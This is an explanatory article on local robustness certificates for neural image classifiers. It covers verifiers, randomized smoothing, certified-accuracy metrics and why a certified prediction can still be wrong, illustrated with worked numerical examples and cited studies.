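# What local robustness certificates show about a neural network's behaviour on all its inputs

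## What a local robustness certificate says

A neural network that classifies images can change its answer when someone alters an image slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples. Testing a network by attacking it proves little when the attack fails, because a stronger one may succeed. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) recount in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had seemed to work. A local robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that the network's prediction stays the same for every input within a stated distance of one given input, so no attack within that distance can change it.

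The people who build a network care about far more than one input, so they usually try to certify a few hundred or a few thousand test inputs and report how many passed. What these proofs establish about all the other inputs depends on what each proof covers.

### Inputs, distances and balls

A classifier is a function that takes a vector, meaning a list of numbers, and returns one class from a fixed list. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels becomes a vector of 3,072 numbers, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel, usually scaled to between 0 and 1. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of such photographs, has ten classes, including ship and deer. A neural network processes the vector in layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector and applies a simple nonlinear function, most often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The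 last layer produces one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. The margin is the amount by which that score exceeds that of a competing class.

Most work in the field uses one of two ways of measuring distance, called norms. The L-infinity distance between two inputs is the largest change in any single coordinate. The L2 distance is the ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If only two coordinates change, one by 0.03 and the other by 0.04, the L-infinity distance is 0.04 and the L2 distance is 0.05. The ball of radius ε around an input x is the set of all inputs within distance ε of x, which is round under L2 and box-shaped under L-infinity.

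Radii under the two norms are not comparable. An L-infinity radius of 8/255, a common choice for CIFAR-10, allows every number in the image to change by up to eight of the 255 brightness steps at once. Changing them all by the full eight steps produces an image at an L2 distance of about 1.74 from the original. Cohen and colleagues note that an L2 radius of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 steps, ten pixels by 80, or a thousand pixels by 8.

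### The formula and its quantifiers

Write F(x) for the class that the network predicts at x. The network is locally robust at x with radius ε if

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε: F(x′) = F(x).

Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, state the condition in this form for the L-infinity norm, and Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, state it for L2. The centre x is one fixed photograph, and "for every" covers only the inputs x′ in the ball around it. A photograph outside that ball needs its own proof. If a second photograph lies inside the ball, the existing proof settles its prediction but not the predictions for all the inputs around it. Letting the centre range over all inputs as well gives a much stronger condition, which, as Tobler and colleagues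 remark, no useful classifier meets everywhere.

The formula compares one prediction with another and does not use the true label. Some authors do include the label. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026), for example, requires F(x′) to equal the correct class throughout the ball, so a misclassified input can never count as robust. Both conventions are in use, so readers of a results table have to check which one applies. Comparing only predictions has the advantage of keeping stability separate from correctness.

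### The simplest certificate

For a linear classifier the proof takes three lines. Suppose the classifier computes w·x + b, where w is a vector of weights and b a constant, and predicts one class when the result is positive and the other when it is negative. Moving the input by δ changes the result by w·δ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the size of w·δ is at most ‖w‖₂ ‖δ‖₂, so the sign cannot flip as long as

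‖δ‖₂ < |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂.

The right-hand side is the margin divided by the norm of the weights. This is the certified radius at x, the distance up to which the prediction is provably constant. With w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 1), the margin is 8, the norm is 5 and the radius is 1.6. The radius cannot be larger, because a step of length 1.6 in the direction opposite to w reaches the decision boundary. For the L-infinity norm, the margin is divided by the sum of the absolute weights, here 7, which gives a radius of about 1.14.

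Such a radius can be very small. In a toy example from *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, Izza and Marques-Silva (2023) used standard software to train a linear classifier on five points of the number line, and it learned to predict class 1 above roughly 0.695. It classifies all five points correctly, but one of them lies at 0.7, where the formula gives a radius of only about 0.005.

### Certificates for networks

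One family of methods computes a Lipschitz constant L, an upper bound on how fast the margin between two classes can change per unit of distance. These methods certify an input x within distance ε if the margin between its predicted class and every other class exceeds L times ε. The check takes milliseconds, but it is conservative because L must hold across the whole input space, including where the margin changes fastest.

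Bound-propagation methods bound the network's outputs over the whole ball. The simplest is interval bound propagation, which Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) used in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* to train networks that are easier to certify. It replaces each input coordinate with the interval of values that the ball allows, then computes, layer by layer, an interval that must contain each neuron's value. If the smallest output margin these intervals allow is positive, the prediction cannot change within the ball.

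Suppose a network has two inputs, two hidden neurons h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and a margin of h₁ − h₂ in favour of one class. At the input (0.5, 0.4), the margin is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If each coordinate can vary by 0.1, interval propagation shows that h₁ is at least 0.7 and h₂ is at most 0.3, so the margin is at least 0.4 and the prediction is certified. If each can vary by 0.25, the lower bound on the margin is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, which is too low to certify the prediction. Yet the true minimum over that ball is 0.3, so the network is robust there. The bound is loose because it combines the lowest h₁, which requires a small x₁, with the highest h₂, which requires a large x₁, and no single input produces both. Interval propagation certifies this prediction only for radii below 0.2, although the prediction is constant for radii up to 0.4.

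A verifier is a program that tries to prove or refute local robustness at an input. It is sound if it never certifies falsely, and complete if it always reaches an answer. Interval propagation is sound but incomplete. Stronger verifiers bound each neuron by linear functions of the input, which keeps some of the dependence that plain intervals lose. They then split the unresolved cases into smaller ones and bound each separately, a procedure called branch and bound. α,β-CROWN works this way, and it won the field's yearly competition in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). A typical task in the competition consists of one network, one input image, one radius and a time limit. A proof or a valid counterexample scores 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and running out of time scores nothing. Even a complete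 verifier can run out of time, because the exact problem is NP-hard and the known algorithms can take exponentially long.

Randomized smoothing produces a certificate without analysing the network's interior. Cohen and colleagues define a new classifier whose prediction at x is the class that the original network returns most often when Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ perturbs x. If that class has probability at least p, with p above one half, the new classifier's prediction stays the same for every input within L2 distance σΦ⁻¹(p) of x, where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, this distance is about 0.64. Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the procedure runs the network on 100,000 noisy copies of x and derives a lower bound on p, with at most a 0.1% chance that the certificate is false.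 The guarantee covers only the new classifier, so the original network, run once on x without noise, may well change its prediction under a small perturbation.

Most certificates also apply to a network that calculates with exact real numbers, whereas deployed networks round their calculations. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, searched for false certificates caused by this difference. On three ordinarily trained image models, the search found them only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, and it refuted no certified test image at the standard radii. The results were worse when an adversary could choose the weights. With inflated constants inserted into the network for handwritten digits, 24 of 9,549 certified test images had a differently classified neighbour within the certified radius, and the results for two other models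 were worse still. Ignoring rounding therefore looks harmless for an honestly trained network, though part of the evidence is only that a search found no counterexamples. Ordinary bugs can do more damage. Tobler and colleagues rescaled the weights of a non-robust digit classifier to exploit an error in an earlier certifier. The certifier then reported that 98.42% of test images were correctly classified and robust at radius 1.58, but Tobler and colleagues could construct adversarial examples for 8,682 of the 10,000.

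### Accuracy, with and without certificates

The input distribution is the probability law that inputs are assumed to follow. Clean accuracy is the probability that the network correctly classifies an unperturbed input drawn from this distribution. Certified robust accuracy at radius ε is the probability that the network classifies such an input correctly and the verifier also issues a certificate for it at that radius. Researchers estimate both probabilities, with some margin of error, from the corresponding fractions of a test set.

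On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues report a certified robust accuracy of 49% at L2 radius 0.5 for a smoothed classifier with a clean accuracy of 67%. The classifier labelled another 18% of the photographs correctly but without a certificate at that radius. Some of these may still be robust. A loose verifier fails to certify some robust inputs, so certified accuracy depends on the verifier as well as the network.

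Terminology varies between papers. The papers by Murray and by Tobler and colleagues use "verified robust accuracy" for the fraction of inputs that are both certified and correctly classified. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) describes it as the fraction of randomly selected inputs that a method certifies as robust, without mentioning correctness. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) distinguishes the share of the whole test set that is both robust and correct from the share of certified inputs that are correct. These three quantities can differ even for a one-dimensional classifier.

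### A running example

In one example, inputs are numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The true label is 1 above 0.5 and 0 below. The classifier has learned the threshold slightly wrong and predicts 1 only above 0.6. It is linear, with weight 1 and constant −0.6, so the certified radius at x is the distance |x − 0.6|. At radius 0.05, every input more than 0.05 from 0.6 gets a certificate.

| Inputs | True label | Prediction | Certified at 0.05 | Share |
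|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.50 | 0 | 0 | yes | 0.50 |
| 0.50 to 0.55 | 1 | 0 | yes | 0.05 |
| 0.55 to 0.60 | 1 | 0 | no | 0.05 |
| 0.60 to 0.65 | 1 | 1 | no | 0.05 |
| 0.65 to 1 | 1 | 1 | yes | 0.35 |

Inputs that are both certified and correctly classified make up 0.50 + 0.35 = 0.85 of the distribution, which is the certified robust accuracy. Another 0.05 is certified but misclassified, so its wrong predictions are provably stable. The remaining 0.10 is not robust, but half of it is classified correctly, which brings clean accuracy to 0.90. The share of inputs with a certificate is also 0.90, but this is a coincidence, because the certified inputs and the correctly classified inputs are different sets. Among certified inputs, 0.85/0.90, or about 94%, are classified correctly.

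Every certificate in this example is true, and the radius is exact, but certificates alone can't support a claim about the classifier as a whole. First, they don't show that its predictions are correct. The certificate at 0.53 proves that the classifier predicts 0 throughout the ball from 0.48 to 0.58, but the right answer at 0.53 is 1.

We can also calculate the shares in the table only because we know the whole distribution. Someone who tested the five inputs 0.1, 0.3, 0.45, 0.7 and 0.9 would find all of them certified and correct, while the true share is 0.85. According to Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, designers would like to know about every relevant ball, but they usually check only those around a set of test inputs and have no guarantee for the others.

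Even if we knew that distribution perfectly, we would not know how the classifier performs on inputs from a different one. Suppose that in use all inputs fall between 0.5 and 0.6. The classifier and its certificates are unchanged, but clean accuracy drops from 0.90 to zero, and half of the wrong answers come with a valid proof of robustness.

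## Why a certified prediction can still be wrong

At 0.53, the classifier in the running example predicts 0 with a valid certificate, but the right answer is 1. Someone who trusts the prediction because of the certificate probably reasons that it is the same for every input within distance ε of x, so no attack that moves x by ε or less can change it, and therefore it is right.

The certificate proves that the prediction is constant near the input, so small attacks cannot change it. The prediction can still be wrong, because the proof only compares the network's answers with one another and does not use the true label.

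If we already know that the prediction at x is correct, and the true label does not change within the ball, the certificate proves that the prediction is correct throughout the ball. A certificate can also help when an attacker may have altered the input. Suppose x began as a clean image x₀, and the attacker moved it by at most ε. Then x₀ lies in the ball around x, so a certificate at x with radius ε proves that F(x₀) = F(x), which means the attack did not change the network's prediction. But if the network misclassifies x₀, it misclassifies x as well. Whether the prediction at x is correct therefore depends on whether the network classifies x₀ correctly, and the best available guide to that is its accuracy on clean images.

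*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with built-in Lipschitz bounds, also notes that if a model is confidently wrong at x, its certificate guarantees only that it stays confidently wrong nearby. To certify correctness, the model would need access to the true label when it makes a prediction, and the tutorial says that "no current paradigm comes close".

### A classifier with a certificate everywhere

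Certificates alone cannot establish that a prediction is correct. A classifier that ignores its input and always answers "ship" gives the same answer under any perturbation, so every input has a true certificate with an infinite radius. On CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are equally common, this classifier is right 10% of the time, as often as random guessing.

The constant classifier's certified robust accuracy is only 10% at every radius, which shows that it is a poor classifier, but it can still score well on average certified radius. This popular measure is the mean of the certified radii over a test set, with zero for each misclassified input, and researchers have used it since 2020 to compare smoothed classifiers. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) proves that a constant classifier can reach an arbitrarily large average if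 the procedure uses enough noisy copies of each input. When all N copies receive the same class, the lower bound p on that class's probability is α^(1/N), where α is the permitted chance of a false certificate. As N grows, p approaches 1 and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p) increases without limit.

Average certified radius, which counts wrong predictions as zero, can rank a classifier that is wrong on half its inputs above one that is always right. In one example, there are two equally common classes and the noise has σ = 1. A constant classifier predicts the same class every time, so its vote is always unanimous but is right on only half the inputs. The other classifier gives the right class with probability 0.9 under noise at every input, so its exact majority vote is never wrong. With 100 noisy copies of each input, the constant classifier averages 0.750 and the other 0.756. With 200 copies the averages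 are 0.913 and 0.909, and the constant classifier stays ahead for every larger number. At the customary 100,000 copies, a unanimous vote gives a radius of about 3.8, so the constant classifier averages about 1.9, while the other cannot exceed 1.28.

This preference has affected real models. Sun and colleagues surveyed papers from leading conferences between 2020 and 2024 and found ten that claimed a new best result with a customised model. Seven of the ten based the claim on the average radius alone, without improving certified accuracy at every radius. On CIFAR-10, the methods with the best averages had lower clean accuracy than plain training on noisy images, and had higher certified accuracy only at larger radii. Sun and colleagues then set a new record for the average radius, partly by discarding hard images during training. They recommend that the field stop using the average radius.

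### Two checks that share a name

Papers use the word "robust" for two different checks on an input x with true label y. The stability check is the local robustness condition from the previous section, which requires F(x′) = F(x) throughout the ball. The label check asks whether

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε: F(x′) = y.

An input x passes the label check exactly when it passes the stability check and the prediction at x is correct. If the prediction equals the label y throughout the ball, it is constant there and correct at x, since x is in the ball. If the prediction is constant throughout the ball and correct at x, it equals y throughout the ball. The constant classifier passes the stability check on every photograph but passes the label check only on photographs of ships.

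Sun and colleagues use "adversarially robust" for stability and "robustly correct" for the label check. Many papers don't give the two separate names, and some use "robust" in another sense. *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) compares four definitions that come from different ways of training a network. Two use the true label, and the other two compare the network's scores at nearby inputs with its scores at x.

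| Definition | Condition for every x′ in the ball | Needs the true label | Can hold when the prediction at x is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification robustness | The predicted class is y | yes | no |
| Strong classification robustness | The score of class y is at least η | yes | no, if η is above 0.5 |
| Standard robustness | The scores differ from those at x by at most δ | no | yes |
| Lipschitz robustness | The scores differ from those at x by at most L times the distance | no | yes |

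Classification robustness is the label check. Strong classification robustness requires the scores to be probabilities that add up to 1. The table omits the stability check because it compares predicted classes, whereas the two label-free definitions compare scores. Casadio and colleagues give the example of a handwritten digit that a network labels 7 with a probability of 51%. If a small perturbation lowers this to 49%, the prediction changes to 9, although the scores have hardly changed. A perturbation that raises it to 91% changes the scores a great deal but leaves the prediction the same. A proof that the scores are stable therefore may not rule out a change in the predicted class.

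Whether a network counts as robust on an image can depend on the definition of robustness. Casadio and colleagues trained small networks on images of clothing and of traffic signs, then ran the verifier Marabou on 200 test images from each collection, at L-infinity radius 0.1. On the network trained with a Lipschitz constraint, 100% of the clothing images met standard robustness, which limits how much the scores can change, but only 34% met classification robustness, which requires the correct label for every input within the radius. For traffic signs, the figures were 97% and 4.5%. Misclassified images automatically fail classification robustness, but they probably account for only part of the gap, since networks with the same training and 100 neurons in the first layer instead of 30 classified 87% of clothing images and 93% of traffic signs correctly. The rest may come from images for which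 the permitted change in the scores was large enough to change the class.

Casadio and colleagues nevertheless prefer definitions without the label. During training, a penalty based on the label penalises a network for a wrong prediction even where that prediction is stable. The ordinary training objective already penalises wrong predictions, so the two terms overlap and their weights no longer have a clear meaning. This is a good reason to keep the label out of the training penalty. But someone deciding whether to act on a prediction wants to know if it is stable but wrong, and the label check would catch that error.

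In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) describe three things "certified defense" can mean: training against worst-case perturbations, measuring the share of test inputs that are both accurate and certified, or checking each new input at run time and abstaining when the check fails. Training and test data come with labels, but at run time the true label is unknown, so the check can test only whether the prediction is stable. Its value there depends on how often it accepts a wrong prediction.

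### How often certified predictions are right

Franco, Lorenz and colleagues measured this on photographs of German traffic signs in *Understanding ReLU Network Robustness Through Test Set Certification Performance* (2024). They trained four small networks to recognise the first ten classes of a standard collection. Two were fully connected, with 210 and 610 neurons, and classified 84.8% and 85.4% of the test images correctly. The other two shared a convolutional design with 4,852 neurons. The one with ordinary training classified 92.7% correctly, and the one with adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data, classified 90.8% correctly.

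Franco and colleagues used GPUPoly, a sound but incomplete verifier that propagates bounds through the network. They ran it on 4,800 test images at 400 L-infinity radii to certify the class the network predicted, whether or not that class was correct. They then used the labels to calculate the shares of all test images that were certified correct (right and stable) and certified incorrect (wrong and stable).

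The certified correct and certified incorrect shares both fall as the radius grows, but the incorrect share falls much faster at first. For the convolutional network with ordinary training, at a radius of about 0.003, roughly 75% of the images were certified correct and 1% certified incorrect. Without the check, 92.7% were correct and 7.3% incorrect. About 99% of the predictions that passed the check were therefore correct. The fully connected networks lost many more correct predictions. When their certified incorrect share had fallen to about 2%, only about 50% of the images were still certified correct.

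Franco and colleagues summarise the effect with round numbers. A modest radius lowers the share of correct predictions from 90% to 80% and the share of wrong ones from 8% to 2%. (The starting shares add up to 98% because the figures are approximate.) Out of 100 images:

| | Before the check | Accepted by the check | Rejected by the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 90 | 80 | 10 |
| Wrong | 8 | 2 | 6 |
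| Share right | 91.8% | 97.6% | 62.5% |

The check rejects 6 of the 8 wrong predictions (75%) and 10 of the 90 right ones (11%). About 98% of the remaining predictions are right, up from about 92% before the check.

A right prediction passes the check with probability 80/90, or 0.89, and a wrong one with probability 2/8, or 0.25. A certificate is therefore about 3.6 times as likely for a right prediction as for a wrong one. Bayes' rule multiplies the initial odds of 90 to 8 by this factor, which gives 40 to 1. A failed check lowers the odds to 10 to 6, so a prediction that fails the check is still more likely to be right than wrong, though it might deserve a second look from a person.

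So a certificate was good evidence, though not proof, that a prediction on these images was correct. The radius was only 0.003 for pixel values between 0 and 1, which is less than one of the 255 brightness steps and about a tenth of the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255. An operator who uses the check to filter out errors can choose whatever radius filters best, but a certificate at 0.003 gives almost no protection against deliberate attacks.

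Franco and colleagues also report how well the radius separates right predictions from wrong ones across all settings. Their measure is the area under a curve, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen right prediction has a larger certified radius than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 50% would mean that the radius carries no information. The convolutional network scored 85.7% with ordinary training and 87.7% with adversarial training, even though adversarial training made it less accurate. The larger fully connected network scored 75.8% and the smaller one 81.4%, although the larger one was slightly more accurate. The filter's quality therefore depends on how easily the verifier can certify the network as well as on the network's accuracy.

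Certificates for rotated, sheared and rescaled images showed a similar pattern on 1,000 test images. Franco and colleagues expect it to carry over to other methods, including randomized smoothing, but they did not test that method or any large network. Their result also concerns familiar data. They prove that a ReLU network's predictions are stable at almost all inputs far enough from the training data.

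The running example shows why predictions certified at a larger radius are often more likely to be correct. The learned threshold of 0.6 is slightly misplaced, so all the errors lie close to it, between 0.5 and 0.6. Raising the radius from 0.05 to 0.1 leaves no errors certified, while 80% of all inputs are still certified.

Errors can also lie far from the boundary. Suppose the classifier is the same, but the true label is 1 both above 0.6 and below 0.1. The classifier might get inputs below 0.1 wrong because its training data contained none. Clean accuracy is again 90%, but the errors now lie at least 0.5 from the threshold, farther than any correct prediction. At radius 0.3, the certified inputs are those below 0.3 and above 0.9, which make up 40% of the distribution. A quarter of these are misclassified, so accepting only certified predictions lowers accuracy from 90% to 75%.

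### The nearest change of class

Researchers often describe a certified radius as a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that this description assumes the input is clean and correctly classified. The radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input with a different predicted class, and the certificate is equally valid whether the prediction at x is right or wrong. A change of class may be an error if the original prediction is right. But if an attacker has already altered x and the prediction is wrong, the nearest change may lead back to the right class or to another wrong one.

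They state as a theorem that a certificate can be for a correct or an incorrect class, so its existence alone gives no information about whether someone has attacked the input. Their example is a constant classifier under randomized smoothing that gives the same class a probability of 0.75 at every input. With σ = 0.5, the smoothing formula from the previous section gives this classifier a certified radius of about 0.34 everywhere.

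The theorem is logically correct, and the constant classifier proves it. But it doesn't rule out using certificates as statistical evidence, and on the traffic signs a certificate considerably raised the odds that a prediction was correct. Cullen and colleagues accept that attacked inputs may tend to have smaller radii, since they often lie near a decision boundary, but they call this a heuristic without theoretical support. In their view, only the absence of a certificate gives reliable information that can guide action. That seems to overstate what a failed check shows, since most of the rejected predictions in the worked example were right.

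Their warning applies more strongly when someone chooses the inputs on purpose. The figures for traffic signs come from ordinary test images, but an attacker can search for the rare input whose label is both wrong and stable. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) showed that such inputs exist for smoothed classifiers. It compared the certified radii of unmodified images with those of altered images that still looked natural but received a wrong label.

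| Dataset | σ | Mean radius, unmodified images | Mean radius, altered and mislabelled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the wrong predictions had a larger average radius than the unmodified images at every noise level, so a rule that accepts predictions with large radii would favour them. On ImageNet, the averages were almost equal at the lowest noise level. At higher levels, the unmodified images had clearly larger radii, but the ranges still overlapped. At σ = 1, the averages differ by 0.40, while the standard deviation among unmodified images is 0.52, so a threshold strict enough to reject most of the wrong predictions would also reject many unmodified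 images. The certificates are still true, as Ghiasi and colleagues point out, because the classifier gives the same answer throughout the ball around each altered image, even though that answer is wrong.

The strongest reply to Cullen and colleagues is that published figures already take correctness into account. According to Brau and colleagues, the metric used throughout the literature is robust accuracy, which counts only inputs that are both correctly classified and robust. *Improving the Certified Robustness of Neural Networks via Consistency Regularization* (2020) also notes that most provable defences are evaluated only on correctly classified examples. A robust but wrong prediction therefore adds nothing to the score, which is why the constant classifier gets only 10% on CIFAR-10.

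This is a good defence of the benchmark, and Cullen and colleagues concede that the usual description of a certificate holds where the true class is known. They are concerned with deployed models, where the true class is unknown. They agree that some protection is better than none, but fear that the word "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other safeguards. Whether it does is an empirical question, and they call for research on how the framing of certificates affects users' expectations.

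A benchmark figure does allow a limited inference about a single certified prediction, if the new input comes from the same distribution as the test set. Let a be the clean accuracy, r the certified robust accuracy and s the share of all inputs with a certificate. The probability that a certified prediction is right is r/s. Papers that report only a and r leave s unknown, but certified errors cannot be more common than errors, so s is at most r + (1 − a). The probability is therefore at least

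r / (r + 1 − a).

For the smoothed ImageNet classifier of Cohen and colleagues, with a = 0.67 and r = 0.49 at radius 0.5, this gives 0.49/0.82, or about 60%. The true value could be anywhere from 60% to 100%. To find it, an evaluator has to run the verifier on the misclassified test inputs too and count how many receive certificates. Franco and colleagues did this for their convolutional network with ordinary training and found that about 99% of certified predictions were right at radius 0.003. The lower bound from a and r alone would have been about 91%.

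## When the true label changes inside the certified region

In the running example, the classifier correctly predicts 0 for the input 0.48, and the certificate at radius 0.05 proves that it predicts 0 everywhere from 0.43 to 0.53. But the true label changes at 0.5, so the classifier is wrong about every input between 0.5 and 0.53. Certified robust accuracy still counts 0.48 as a success, because it compares every prediction in the ball with the label at the centre.

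Every certified-accuracy figure therefore assumes that the centre's label is right for the whole ball. The usual justification for images is that people cannot see such small changes, or at least do not care about them. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes human perception as "unaffected by small perturbations of its input". Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, call the assumption "truth proximity". They accept it for images that look alike to the people who supply the labels, but note that it does not hold in general.

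### Two ways to count an error

Write c(x) for the true label of x. Learning theory has two versions of robust risk, the probability that the ball around a random input x contains an error. Constant-in-the-ball risk is the probability that

for some x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε: F(x′) ≠ c(x).

Exact-in-the-ball risk is the probability that

for some x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε: F(x′) ≠ c(x′).

Constant-in-the-ball risk compares each prediction with the centre's label, and exact-in-the-ball risk compares it with the point's own label. The names come from *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019); Diochnos and colleagues call the same two quantities corrupted-instance risk and error-region risk. Constant-in-the-ball risk is the probability that an input fails the label check from the previous section. Certified robust accuracy therefore estimates one minus this risk,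 or a lower value if the verifier fails to certify some robust inputs.

In the running example, the classifier is wrong between 0.5 and 0.6, so an input fails the exact version if the ball of radius 0.05 around it reaches into that interval.

| Inputs | Constant-in-the-ball | Exact-in-the-ball | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.45 | passes | passes | 0.45 |
| 0.45 to 0.50 | passes | fails | 0.05 |
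| 0.50 to 0.65 | fails | fails | 0.15 |
| 0.65 to 1 | passes | passes | 0.35 |

The classifier scores 0.85 under the first definition and 0.80 under the second. The difference comes from the inputs between 0.45 and 0.50, which have the right prediction and a valid certificate but lie close to inputs that the classifier gets wrong.

The constant-in-the-ball risk can also be the stricter of the two. A perfect classifier, with its threshold at 0.5, makes no errors, so its exact-in-the-ball risk is zero at every radius. Its constant-in-the-ball risk at radius 0.05 is 0.10, because its prediction changes, correctly, within the ball of every input between 0.45 and 0.55. Gourdeau and colleagues note that neither risk bounds the other. They also give an example where the true function has the highest possible constant-in-the-ball risk, 1. The label in this example is whether a chosen set of bits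 contains an odd number of ones, so flipping a single bit in the set changes the label of any input.

At large radii, a classifier that ignores the input can score higher than the perfect classifier under the constant version. At radius 0.3, the perfect classifier passes only on inputs below 0.2 and above 0.8, so it scores 0.40, while a classifier that always answers 0 scores 0.50. When the ball covers the whole input space, a constant function minimises constant-in-the-ball risk, while the true labelling function minimises exact-in-the-ball risk, according to *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023).

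The two definitions can also give very different measures of how much change a classifier withstands. Diochnos and colleagues studied rules that output 1 only if every bit in some list is 1, applied to random strings of bits. Suppose the true rule lists five bits, and the learned rule lists those five and 95 others. The learned rule almost always outputs 0, and by their formula an attacker has to flip about 50 bits on average to change its output. But an attacker can set the five relevant bits to 1 with at most five flips, which makes the true label 1 while the learned rule almost always still outputs 0.

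Researchers mostly use the constant version because it requires only the label at the centre, which the test set supplies, whereas the exact version requires the true label of every point in the ball. The constant version is also the right one for some tasks. If someone has tampered with a scanned digit and the aim is to recover what the writer wrote, the original label remains correct even when the altered scan looks like something else. Gourdeau and colleagues prefer the exact version because they want an attack to count only when it makes the classifier disagree with the true label. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (2022) also uses the exact version, because many inputs in its learning problems lie near the decision boundary, where the label is most likely to change.

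### Digits that become other digits

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "invariance-based adversarial examples" for altered inputs whose true label has changed while the prediction has stayed the same. The running example contains them between 0.45 and 0.50. A certificate rules out ordinary adversarial examples within its radius, but not these. If the true label changes somewhere in the ball, the certificate guarantees that the prediction will not change with it.

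One simple example uses MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. A classifier first rounds every pixel to black or white. Almost all MNIST pixels are close to black or white, so changes of somewhat less than 0.5 rarely affect the rounded image, and the classifier is very stable. But an image that people read as a 4 can round to the same image as a 1, and the classifier then gives both the same label.

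In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested how often small changes to MNIST digits change what people see. For each of 100 test digits, they searched the training set for a similar digit of another class, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and moved the test digit towards its match as far as an L-infinity radius permitted. One of the researchers also altered 50 random test digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of them unmodified. They were unanimous on 98 of the 100 unmodified images.

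| How the digits were altered | L-infinity radius | Share that people read as a new digit |
|---|---|---|
| Automatically | 0.3 | 21% |
| By hand | 0.3 | 26% |
| Automatically | 0.4 | 37% |
| By hand | 0.4 | 88% |

These rates depend on how label changes were counted. Tramèr and colleagues say that at least 70% of the people had to agree on the new digit. But for the automatic changes at radius 0.3, Jacobsen and colleagues had earlier reported that level of agreement on only 14 of 100 images, so the 21% probably includes every image whose most common label changed, even if fewer than 70% agreed on it. The same doubt matters little for the 88% because that rate is so high.

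Tramèr and colleagues then tested the altered digits on a network with a certified robust accuracy of at least 87% at radius 0.4. The certificates were correct, but the alterations had changed the true labels of many of the images. On the 100 automatically altered digits, the network's predictions matched the original labels 96% of the time, but matched the labels people gave to the altered images only 63% of the time. On the 50 digits altered by hand, its predictions matched people's labels 12% of the time.

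We can roughly estimate this network's exact-in-the-ball accuracy. If the 50 digits are typical, about 12% of test images keep their true label throughout the ball, or at least kept it when one person tried to change it. On the other 88%, a network whose prediction is constant across the ball must be wrong somewhere. This network's prediction could change with the label only on images that lack a certificate, which are at most 13% of the test set. Its accuracy under the exact definition is therefore at most about 25%, compared with 87% under the usual definition.

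Training for robustness seems to make the problem worse. An ordinary network agreed with the new label on 51% of the digits that people relabelled after automatic alteration at radius 0.4, while a network adversarially trained at radius 0.3 agreed on 16%. For digits altered at radius 0.3, the figures were 33% and 0%, but they rest on only about 20 images, and Jacobsen and colleagues had found 0% for their ordinary network too. More convincingly, when Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks at radii from 0 to 0.4, agreement with people fell as the training radius grew.

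A radius of 0.4 is extreme, however. It lets a black pixel go from 0 to 0.4 and a white pixel from 1 to 0.6, and it is almost 13 times the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255. For photographs, Tramèr and colleagues rely on individual examples rather than a new human study. They replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple at an L2 distance of 19, while random noise of the same size was imperceptible. That distance is 38 times the radius of 0.5 at which Cohen and colleagues reported 49% certified accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues also cite L-infinity results in which a change of 16/255 can make a cat look like a shower-curtain print, changes of 25/255 reliably fooled human labellers on CIFAR-10, and changes of 32/255 can blend one CIFAR-10 class into another. These changes are two to four times as large as 8/255.

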